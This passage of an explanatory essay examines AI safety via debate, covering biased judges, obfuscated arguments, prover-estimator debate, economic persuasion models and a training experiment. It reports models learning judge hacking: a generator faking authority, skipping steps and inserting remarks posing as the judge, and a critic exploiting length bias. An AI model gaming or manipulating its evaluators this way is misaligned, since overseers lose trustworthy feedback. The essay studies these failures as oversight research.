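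The assumption that errors are independent is also optimistic, because a biased judge makes the same error repeatedly. When errors are random, an honest advocate can use the arguments that the judge happens to assess correctly, but a strong enough bias leaves no such arguments. If "you would be letting him die" moves the daughter whatever she has just heard, that one reply beats every opening for honouring the document, and having more openings doesn't help.

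The experiment with handwritten digits shows both effects. The image classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when the two players chose the pixels and the liar had committed to one digit, so the contest removed most of its errors. The errors on random pixels had been scattered across the digits, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the rules let players reveal only the lit parts of an image, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

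*Judge hacking* means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Researchers have since seen language models learn it when trained on debates, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same selection effect in AI systems that do research. If developers train such systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

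### Whether a rival can protect the judge

Supporters of debate can accept all of this and still expect honesty to win, if judges' errors rarely rule out every honest line of argument. They rely on the proposal's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim holds for a given judge, Irving and colleagues expect both advocates to end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

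Irving and colleagues' best illustration is a game about a picture that the judge can't see. The honest advocate says it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. The liar says it shows a dog on a lawn, and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest advocate answers that a blade of grass would extend to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, until the dispute comes down to one pixel, which the honest advocate can reveal. In informal games on a website built for the purpose, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie. They added that someone could easily believe this about cats and dogs while doubting it about complex moral questions.

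Their main worry about human judges was *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both advocates know to be true but the judge rejects. They listed majority votes, training, better instructions, and choosing judges by tests of open-mindedness as possible remedies. They wrote that it might also be enough to know which questions people judge badly and keep those out of debate.

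A more drastic danger is that an advocate could find words that take control of the judge's mind. The 2018 paper proposes keeping statements short, so that an attack needs several of them, and relying on the opponent to win by exposing the attempt. In the online discussion of the paper, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that this works only if the opponent can reliably spot the same weakness in the judge, recognise that the other side is trying to use it, and find a way to convince the judge before the attack takes effect. Dai asked how anyone could know that all human weaknesses meet these conditions.

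Equal skill helps with the first two conditions, because a copy of the attacker should know the same tricks, but it helps much less with the third. If one sentence about her father's last breath throws the daughter into a panic, her other adviser can explain exactly what happened only after she has read it. Whether she can then calm down and discount the sentence depends on her. An equally skilled opponent therefore gives full protection only against weaknesses that a warning can undo.

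In an online exchange about a similar scheme, a critic pointed out that an advocate who is about to lose has a strong incentive to accuse its opponent of manipulation and tell the judge that reading further would be dangerous. The judge could ask for an explanation, but the accuser could invent one and include its own manipulation in it. Ignoring such warnings leaves the judge exposed to real attacks, but heeding them lets whichever advocate gives the first warning win the debate.

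Irving and colleagues had suggested that early attacks might be easy to notice, for instance if an advocate suddenly began to win whenever it spoke first. Dai doubted this too, because an attack might work just as well when the advocate spoke second, or only on topics where it could pass for an ordinary argument. A judge easily swayed by conspiracy theories might be vulnerable only on questions about history and current events, so the overall record would look normal.

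Irving and Christiano, two of the paper's authors, conceded a good deal in their replies. Irving agreed that limiting the length of statements for safety would require more rounds, which could become impractical when the answer is as large as a novel or a computer program. He also thought that a better understanding of what good debates look like could lead to better instructions for judges. Christiano said he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack" and thought that short statements would help but not solve the problem.

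### Flaws that neither side can find

The examples so far assume that the honest advocate knows where the lie is. Real advocates have limited time and computing power, and an equally skilled opponent may be sure that a conclusion is false but unable to say what is wrong with the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found this when they had people debate physics problems. They chose judges who passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would find the problems hard.

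At first the dishonest players relied on simpler tricks, which Barnes and Christiano stopped by changing the rules. For example, players used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers introduced cross-examination. With AI advocates, this means saving a copy of the advocate when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can ask the copy what it meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't change its answer to fit.

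The scoring caused another problem. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. If the judge picks whichever estimate looks better after the fact, a player who says 99.99% will beat one who honestly says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Under a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the honest player scores better on average. The new rule changes the value of the game even though the advocates and the judge are no better than before.

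The researchers had no such fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose an advocate defending a false claim F picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The advocate then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and nobody in the debate knows which one. An opponent who picks one to challenge will almost always choose a true one and lose.

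Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest advocate can say that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest advocate knows that at least one of these claims is false, but an advocate who could say which for every X could find the factors. A judge might learn to distrust this argument because it turns an easy question into a notoriously hard one. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no obvious way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps being right, and a dishonest opponent could say that any of them surely contained a mistake.

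In both situations, one advocate says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably has a flaw, and every step the judge checks looks fine. The verdict is then likely to depend on how much the judge trusts long arguments in general, which has nothing to do with the case. Equal skill doesn't solve this, because neither advocate can find the flaw.

This narrows the guarantee provided by the PSPACE theorem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the advocates have limited computing power, judges can trust roughly those conclusions whose full argument the advocates could write out and have checked, a much smaller class known as MA. They had hoped that advocates could show an enormous argument was sound by exploring only small parts of it.

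#### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to change who has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two advocates different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down too. At each level, she gains or loses depending on whether Bob's new estimates conflict with his old ones in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

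Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the claim is true, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is zero. Bob no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to report his uncertainty honestly, and Alice can profit on average only if she knows something he doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gains close to zero without using vastly more computing power than she does, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts.

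This protection has a price. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, most of the literature will still favour it even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A chain of reasoning in which one weak link ruins everything is much less stable. When the only available arguments for a true claim are fragile, the procedure rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since they can't tell true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from how the first version had defined stability.)

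Rejection is a safe default when it means leaving things as they are, as when a programmer proposes a change to working software. It is less helpful in the daughter's case, where the choice is between treating and not treating. If the procedure rejects fragile arguments on both sides, she has no verdict, and if she had to decide by default, the choice of default would determine whether treatment goes ahead.

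In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it solved her original examples. She had wanted a way to separate sound arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving added that the method relies on Bob knowing what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer through her argument in ways Bob can't follow. The proof therefore requires equal ability, along with much else.

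Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if human judges consistently rated cheerful claims as likely and gloomy ones as unlikely. Alice writes the smaller claims and chooses among them, so she could word them to suit the bias. Bob would have to give either estimates that match the judge's biased answers but contradict one another, or accurate estimates that contradict the judge. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. He explained that debate is a shortcut for a much longer process in which people would examine every branch of an argument. If the judge's biases would spoil that longer process, debate can't be expected to correct for them.

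### Judges with the wrong starting beliefs

Kovařík and Carey's model helps show when a judge's bias does harm and when it ends up having no effect. They describe the world as a long list of facts and the question being debated as a calculation based on some of them. The advocates take turns revealing facts, and lying is pointless because the judge can check. The judge starts with beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them correctly, and stops listening after a set number of turns each.

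If the honest advocate has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, the judge will learn the answer whatever she believed at the start, unless she had ruled it out completely. A daughter who firmly believes that her father never had the document witnessed will change her mind when she sees the witness's signature. A judge's bias is therefore fairly harmless on questions that evidence can fully settle.

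The judge's error can be as large as possible if there is even one more relevant fact than the debaters have time to present. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions hold, all ten do hold, and each side gets five turns. The honest advocate confirms five conditions, and its opponent talks about something else. A judge who gives each unconfirmed condition a 50% chance of holding will give the claim a 3% chance of being true, while a judge who gives each one a 99% chance will give the claim 95%. Both judges heard the same debate and reasoned correctly, so they disagree only because they started with different beliefs about the five unconfirmed conditions.

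Dishonest advocates can create this shortage of time on purpose. Kovařík and Carey describe distracting evidence, which raises an unlikely problem in one turn and takes the other side several turns to explain away. A judge who runs out of patience goes with a first impression. Their model can also produce the swings of opinion that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which whoever speaks last wins. These are worst-case examples, but Kovařík and Carey warn that such behaviour might become normal with a biased judge.

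When the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim, their model gives an exact formula on the log-odds scale. With *n* turns each, a judge ends at

starting log-odds + the *n* strongest points in favour − the *n* strongest points against

Suppose ten small signs that the daughter's father enjoys his life are each worth 0.5 in favour of antibiotics, and three strong points against them are worth 1 each. She starts at 0. If she heard everything, she would end at 5 − 3 = +2, or 88% in favour of treatment. After three turns each, she is at 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, or 18%. Nobody has lied or argued badly, and she has no bias, but the short debate has favoured the side whose evidence comes in larger pieces. She would favour treatment only after seven turns each.

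An unjustified starting belief puts one side at a fixed disadvantage here, as bias did in the additive model. If the judge started at −3, even all the evidence would leave her at −1, or 27%, and a longer debate couldn't help.

The formula also requires the judge to know which pieces of evidence are independent. Three reports that the father smiled at lunch may all come from one nurse. If each is worth 1 and the daughter adds them up, she gets 3, or 95%, when the total should be about 1, or 73%. An opponent can point out an overlap this obvious. Subtler overlaps are a known weakness. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine evidence that shares the same hidden uncertainties.

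Some ways of exploiting a judge fall outside this kind of model. Kovařík and Carey mention bribes and threats, which can work as long as the judge believes them, even if the advocate couldn't carry them out. One countermeasure would be a second debate about whether the first was fair, but they note that this could be harder to judge than the original question.

### Letting one side overturn the judge

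If perfect players will find a judge's errors anyway, the rules could openly allow for this. Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed such a rule in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Alice tries to prove a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark some types of question on which he distrusts the judge, and he can replace the judge's answers to those questions with any answers he likes. He may mark only a small fraction of questions, ε, which represents how often the designers think the judge could be wrong.

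Under this rule, if both players have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when her argument would still succeed after any set of changes to that fraction of the judge's answers. If the judge is wrong no more often than that, one such set of changes corrects all of the judge's mistakes. So a judge who made no mistakes would also accept any statement Alice can prove.

Suppose Bob can overturn one in a hundred answers from the judge who thinks 91 is prime. If Alice claims there are 26 primes, Bob corrects the judge on 91 and wins. If she gives the true total of 25, he leaves the mistake in place, leads the debate to 91 and wins. She can't prove either number, but she can prove that there are fewer than 30 primes, because this judge would count 26 and Bob can change that total by only one. Letting Bob overturn answers stops the judge's mistake from making a false claim win, but it also stops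 Alice from proving precise claims.

Bob would need to decide in advance how to treat every question that might arise, and a full list would be too long to write. Hilton and Irving suggest taking a saved copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it each time so that its answers stay consistent. But Bob still needs to have thought through a great deal before the debate begins.

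A deeper problem is that ε depends on which questions it is measured over. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but advocates choose the questions that reach the judge, and they may choose very strange ones. If 40% of the questions in trained debates fall within that 1%, the judge will be wrong 40% of the time. In the prime-counting game, the judge's error rate is 1% over all the numbers and 100% in the debates that perfect players steer to 91. Designers could instead measure ε over the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe from the advocates' behaviour, but they would then have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong about questions chosen by players who benefit from the judge's mistakes.

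A commenter raised the opposite difficulty. Suppose the question is whether a particular program will ever stop running, and the judge is an oracle that knows this about every program. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give, so Bob could overturn every one of them and Alice could prove nothing. The daughter's question may have the same problem. The questions about her father, his document and his pneumonia are a tiny part of all the questions she could be asked, so allowing Bob to overturn even a small fraction of her answers might let him discard her judgement on the whole case.

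The same discussion covered how to choose ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judges with teams of experts who take much longer, which gives an estimate if the designers know the right set of questions. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, which makes the allowance for human error about as large as it can be while the system stays useful.

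## When rivalry between advocates corrects a biased judge

The judges in the last section failed to find the truth because they made mistakes. Economists have also studied judges who reason perfectly but depend on advocates for the facts. These studies provide the best theoretical support for the view that opposing advocates cancel out, and some of the results also hold for judges who start out prejudiced.

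### A prosecutor alone, then with an opponent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) begins with a prosecutor who has no opponent. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts whenever guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can design the investigation however he likes, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

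If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. Anyone it points to is 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict all 60. She convicts 30 innocent people even though she has no bias, has heard no lies and has made no error.

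Now suppose there is also a defence advocate, who wants acquittals and can order tests too. The prosecutor's 60 convictions are fragile because the judge is only just willing to convict. Suppose the defence orders a test that proves guilt conclusively for one in 30 guilty defendants and gives no result for anyone else. One of the 60 is now certainly guilty, and the other 59 include 29 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Each of those 59 has a just over 49% chance of being guilty, so the judge acquits them all, and convictions fall from 60 to one.

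The prosecutor could have avoided this by revealing the whole truth, which guarantees him 30 convictions whatever the defence does. The defence can hold him to 30 in the same way, so the value of the game is 30 convictions. In principle, the judge could reach that number by convicting some innocent people and acquitting some guilty ones, but Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this can't happen in equilibrium.

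Suppose the defence's tests fail to clear some innocent defendants completely, and the most helpful of its inconclusive results is ten times as likely for an innocent person as for a guilty one. The prosecutor can order a test that points to every guilty defendant and to only one innocent defendant in 24. When someone has both results, the odds of guilt are 30/70 × 1/10 × 24, or about 1.03, which is just enough to convict. The judge then convicts all the guilty, plus a few innocent people whom the defence didn't fully clear, and the total rises above 30. Whatever doubt the defence leaves, the prosecutor can find a test strong enough to exploit it. The defence can prevent this only by clearing every innocent defendant beyond doubt, and then the judge knows that everyone else is guilty. The same argument with the sides swapped stops the prosecutor from leaving doubt. (In Ravindran and Cui's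 version the judge convicts at 60%, which changes the numbers but not the reasoning.)

This is the strongest form of cancellation. Once all the facts are out, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the judge first put the probability of guilt at 30% or 3%, or on how sure she wants to be before convicting.

### What full disclosure depends on

The proof assumes that the advocates have exactly opposed interests, that each can order any test, including a conclusive one, and that the judge sees the true results and updates correctly. Ravindran and Cui show that disclosure stays nearly complete when interests are only nearly opposed. It also generally survives when each side can only repeat one imperfect test as often as it likes, as when two lobbyists choose how many people a scientist will test for the effects of a chemical. If there are more than two possible verdicts, the advocates may hold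 back some facts, but only ones that wouldn't change the decision. For example, a politician who would pass a strong climate law whether the threat was medium or high might never learn which it was, but she would learn if it was low.

The result can fail when the advocates have only a few tests to choose from. In a deliberately artificial example, one advocate wins only if the judge's belief lands on exactly 25% or 75%, and the other wins only at 26% or 74%. Either advocate alone would run an informative test that moves the judge from 50% to one of its targets. When they compete, both run a nearly useless test that moves her belief by about one point, because that is enough to make the rival miss its targets. She ends up between 47% and 53% and learns less than she would have from either advocate alone.

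An older paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), shows how rivalry can inform even an unsophisticated judge. In its model, advocates can prove the facts they report and can leave facts out, but can't fake any. For example, a seller might prove that a product meets one safety standard without mentioning a stricter one that it fails. Unlike a sophisticated buyer, an unsophisticated one wouldn't be suspicious of the omission, but a rival would point out the failure, because whatever hurts the seller helps the rival. If both sides know all the facts and can disclose them for free, all the relevant facts come out.

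Whether advisers have opposed interests matters much more here than how many there are. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes an official who must decide on a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Two experts know which it is, but each probably wants the policy adopted regardless. Suppose each has only a 10% chance of sharing the official's aims. An official who hears one expert decides correctly 55% of the time. One who hears both, and rejects the policy if either advises against it, decides correctly only 59.5% of the time. Two copies of an AI model could easily share a preference in the same way, which is one reason for the rule that one of them must lose.

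Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that an extra adviser can leave the listener worse off when disclosing a fact is expensive, because advisers may disclose less if they expect others to do it.

### A judge who starts at 9 to 1 against the truth

Full disclosure corrects a prejudiced judge only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh her prejudice. Suppose a judge starts with a 10% belief in the true answer, or odds of 1 to 9. Conclusive evidence would correct her, because it rules out the other answer. But if all the available evidence together is only five times as likely under the true answer as under the other one, her odds rise to 5 to 9, a belief of 36%, and she decides wrongly. A judge who started at even odds would have reached 83% on the same evidence.

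Better advocates can't help her, since they have nothing left to reveal. If there were a second, independent body of equally strong evidence, it would move her to odds of 25 to 9, or 74%. The judge's bias therefore decides the outcome when all the available evidence together is too weak to outweigh it.

Rivalry also stops drawing out facts in this situation, because neither advocate gains by revealing anything if nothing either could reveal would move the judge's belief past 50%. She might hear no evidence, and her verdict would be the same.

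### Whether the disadvantaged side can bring more evidence

Evidence often comes in many small pieces, and the side the judge is prejudiced against can find more of them. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, argued that this can remove a jury's bias completely, even if the jury doesn't realise that both sides are showing it only selected evidence.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) models a jury that must estimate the defendant's share of the fault, *p*. Gathering evidence is like flipping a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. Each flip costs the same, heads help the plaintiff, and tails help the defendant. Both sides know *p*, and each shows the jury only the flips that help its case. The jury treats the flips it sees as a random sample. Its prejudice is represented by imaginary flips seen before the trial, and its estimate is the share of heads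 among those flips and the ones shown at trial.

Froeb and Kobayashi worked through numerical examples, and the jury arrived at the true *p*. A simplified version shows why. Let *a* and *b* be the heads and tails that the jury imagines it has already seen, and let *H* and *T* be the numbers that the two sides show it. The jury's estimate is

(a + H) ÷ (a + b + H + T)

One more head raises this estimate by an amount proportional to *b* + *T*, and one more tail lowers it by an amount proportional to *a* + *H*. On average, it takes 1/*p* flips to get a head and 1/(1 − *p*) flips to get a tail. Each side stops when its next piece of evidence would cost more than it gains. When both have stopped,

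(a + H) ÷ (b + T) = p ÷ (1 − p)

which makes the jury's estimate exactly *p*, whatever *a* and *b* were.

Suppose the defendant is 70% at fault, and moving the estimate from 0 to 100% is worth the price of 1,000 flips. Before a fair jury that starts with 10 imaginary heads and 10 imaginary tails, the plaintiff shows 137 heads and the defendant shows 53 tails. Before a jury that starts with 2 imaginary heads and 18 imaginary tails, which is 9 to 1 against the plaintiff, they show 145 heads and 45 tails. Both juries end up with 147 heads and 63 tails, or 70%. The plaintiff works harder to make up for the second jury's prejudice, and the defendant works less because that jury already favors it.

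The correction fails if the favoured side is already presenting no evidence, because it cannot present any less. If the same stake is worth only 100 flips, the defendant before the prejudiced jury shows nothing, the plaintiff shows 15 or 16 heads, and the estimate stops at about 49%. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, point out that strong prejudice also affects whether people go to court, and that it lowers the quality of the cases that plaintiffs bring and that defendants choose to fight.

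Farmer and Pecorino also found that bias in how a jury weighs evidence generally survives. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury gives one side a head start but weighs new evidence fairly. Suppose instead that a jury gives neither side a head start but counts every tail as four. The two sides would still show heads and tails in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the jury would treat this as 7 to 12 and put the defendant's fault at 37%. Enough evidence can outweigh a head start, but it can't correct unfair weighting, which distorts each new piece of evidence as much as the earlier ones. In the contest formulas, the term for a court's bias in weighing evidence has the same effect.

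### When arguments cost almost nothing

Froeb and Kobayashi's litigants paid for every flip, whereas an AI advocate can produce another argument for almost nothing. Whether their result survives depends on which cost has fallen. In the simplified model, as long as both sides produce evidence,

estimate = cost of a tail ÷ (cost of a head + cost of a tail)

If AI cuts every flip to a thousandth of the cost, both costs fall in proportion and the estimate stays at *p*. The result becomes more robust, because the favoured side no longer drops out. This is roughly what would happen if AI advocates searched real records much faster than people can.

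The truth affects the estimate only because it makes favourable evidence easier to find. If writing a convincing point takes the same effort for either side, whether or not the point has any basis, the estimate is 50% however much the defendant is at fault. In intermediate cases, the estimate falls between *p* and 50%. With *p* at 90%, finding a head takes about 1.1 flips on average and finding a tail takes 10. If presenting each piece of evidence takes as much effort as another 10 flips, the totals are 11.1 and 20, and the estimate falls to 64%. If flipping became easier but presenting did not, the estimate would move closer to 50%.

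The rules of an AI debate usually limit how much each side can say, instead of charging for it. Suppose each side may show 100 pieces of evidence and can produce them with almost no effort. Both will show 100, whatever the truth is. The jury that began with 2 heads and 18 tails ends at 102 to 118, or 46%, and a jury with the opposite prejudice ends at 54%. Both are close to even, but the truth has had no influence, so the small remaining prejudice decides every verdict. A more discerning judge would consider how strong each piece of evidence was, but the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people often respond to quantity alone.

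When expert evidence is cheap to gather, the outcome of a trial can be biased even if the court is impartial. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, modelled two sides that consult experts about how much harm a defendant has caused. All the experts are credible, each side shows the court only its most favourable report, and the court gives both reports equal weight. When low estimates are common and very high ones are rare but have no upper limit, expensive searching tends to favour the defendant and cheap searching favours the plaintiff.

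For example, suppose the estimates follow an exponential distribution with an average of $100,000, the true figure. If each side consults ten experts and the court averages the two sides' most favorable reports, the expected award is about $151,000. If each consults a thousand, it is about $374,000. The award rises because the plaintiff's best report keeps getting higher, while the defendant's can't go below zero. More searching therefore moves the expected award further from the true figure, even though both sides search equally well and nobody lies.

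### Rivals who argue over what the facts mean

The advocates in these models bring new facts, and the judge knows how to interpret them. In 2021 the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam instead studied persuaders who compete to interpret facts everyone already has. An interpretation here is a story about how likely the facts would have been if each answer were true. The listener adopts the interpretation that makes the known facts least surprising given what she already believed.

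Bayes' rule limits how well an interpretation can fit the facts if it also changes the judge's mind. If an interpretation raises her belief in an answer from *q* to *r*, it can give the facts a probability of at most *q*/*r*. One that moves her from 10% to 50% therefore gives them a probability of at most 20%. The opposing advocate can offer an interpretation that gives them a probability of 100%, by claiming that they were bound to turn up whichever answer was right. If the judge adopts that interpretation, her belief stays at 10%.

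The advocate who wants her to keep her view can thus always offer a better fit than the one who wants to change it. This protects her from nonsense that a single persuader might talk her into, but it also protects her prejudices. Suppose the daughter leans towards giving her father antibiotics, and one advocate argues that his signed refusal shows what he would want now. The other replies that almost anyone with a clear mind would sign such a document out of fear of dementia, whatever they came to want once they had it. On that interpretation, his signature gives her no evidence of what he would want now, so she still leans towards antibiotics.

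The judge could make it harder to win with an interpretation tailored to the known facts by asking both advocates to commit to predictions before they see new evidence. Such an interpretation has no automatic advantage in predicting new facts. But she would need new facts that bear on the question, and the two sides would have to agree on what each interpretation predicted.

### Rivals who each know part of the truth

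In the full-disclosure models, either advocate could reveal the whole truth, so neither could gain by hiding part of it. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies rivals who each know only their own part of the truth.

The main example is two sellers with similar products. Suppose each product is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other, and the buyer purchases one if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be good. If both sellers are honest and she chooses at random between two good products, each seller makes a sale 37.5% of the time. Now suppose the first seller always calls its product good, while the second stays honest. The buyer learns nothing from the first seller's claim, so she still thinks its product is 50% likely to be good. She therefore buys it whenever the second seller admits that its own product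 is bad. The first seller's sales rise to 50%, so the two sellers can't both stay honest for long. The second seller can't expose the first, because it knows nothing about the first seller's product.

The buyer can restore honesty by committing in advance to a different rule. Under one such rule, her chance of buying from the first seller equals the probability that only its product is good, plus half the probability that both are. A seller who always claims to be good then returns to a 37.5% chance of a sale and gains nothing from the claim. But if the buyer is 80% sure that the first product is good and certain that the second is bad, she must still buy nothing one time in five. People would find this rule hard to follow, though developers could build it into an AI judge.

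This sort of concealment doesn't always do much damage. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) considers many candidates for one job, each with a small chance of being good. If all the others are honest, a candidate who reveals nothing gets the job whenever the rest turn out to be bad, about 37% of the time, so candidates won't all stay honest here either. But even when every candidate is selective about what to reveal, the employer gets about 79% of the value that full information would give. Two copies of one AI model should do better than these candidates or sellers, at least while both know the same things.

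### Moral weights as evidence

Rivalry should help the daughter with the factual parts of her decision. If someone forged her father's signature, or if antibiotics are unlikely to cure his pneumonia, one advocate has a strong reason to prove it and the other can't refute the proof, so she would learn it even if she would rather not.

After that, the daughter still has to decide how much an old refusal should count against the apparent happiness of a man who has forgotten it. The full-disclosure results assume that advocates can't fake evidence, but nobody can check a claim about moral weight the way they could check a signature. The results also assume that the judge updates correctly, which requires knowing how much more likely she would be to hear an argument if its conclusion were right than if it were wrong. The daughter doesn't know this for the argument that a person's earlier self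 may bind the later one, because two superhuman advocates could make a moving case on either side.

Her horror of letting anyone die may also make every argument for honouring the document sound heartless. If so, her bias weakens each of those arguments instead of giving the other side a head start, and more arguments won't overcome it.

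## Experiments that set copies of one model against each other

Experimenters have to create the equality between rivals that economists can simply assume. The easiest way is to have one AI model argue both sides of a question. Experimenters use questions with known answers and measure how often the judge gets them right. Two copies of a model share the same *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so they can draw on the same facts and persuasive techniques. Nobody has two superhuman advocates to test yet, and these experiments are the closest substitute.

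Shared weights don't make a model equally good at every job, though. In many of the experiments, one copy writes a solution to a problem and the other attacks it, and a particular judge may make one role much easier than the other.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. It used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. One copy of a model, the *generator*, wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and another copy, the *critic*, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight times on each debate, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so a 6–2 split gave the winner 0.75 and the loser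 0.25. The generator and the critic learned from these rewards, while the judge stayed the same. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

For comparison, the researchers trained a generator without a critic, so it only had to convince the same judge. They trained another on the true answers, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect feedback. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to check the results.

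They also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If the judge accepts *a* correct and *b* wrong solutions, and rejects *c* correct and *d* wrong ones, the correlation is

(ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. It is right 85% of the time, and the correlation between its verdicts and correctness is 0.63. Then suppose the generator learns to exploit the judge, which now accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The judge is still right 72% of the time, because most solutions are correct, but the correlation has dropped to 0.20. The share of solutions it accepts has risen from 75% to 96%, so training would seem to be going very well to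 anyone looking only at the generator's rewards.

This is roughly what happened to the generator without a critic. Its rewards rose while the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth steadily fell, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. It had learned to sound more authoritative than its work justified, skip steps, and insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

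With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth held up for much longer. The generator still took shortcuts, but it didn't develop the same tactics, and the judge kept working through the mathematics step by step. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked as follows:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

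The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The gain is only two points, based on four runs with a critic and three without, and only one run used true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

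They put more weight on what happened after the peak, when accuracy with a critic stayed near its best level as training went on, while accuracy without one fell. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so the two points understate the value of a method that stays near its best.

### The critic that won almost every debate

All debate runs in that comparison had a limit on the length of the critic's replies. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. It wrote longer and longer critiques and was soon winning on almost every problem.

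This is the most direct evidence so far on whether equal advocates cancel out. The two sides shared every weight, so neither copy had an ability the other lacked. The generator could also write at length, since the length limits in the later runs never applied to its solution. Yet the judge's preference for length helped the critic far more than the generator. Kenton and colleagues don't explain the imbalance. One likely reason is that the critic could see the finished solution when it wrote, and the generator couldn't reply.

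In the additive model, the judge's bias was a large term favouring one role, and equal skill did not remove it. Training also increased that term, because the critic got more reward whenever it found a better way to use the bias. This matches the pessimistic prediction. Such one-sided verdicts are also useless for training, since a generator that loses every debate gets the same reward for a right answer as for a wrong one.

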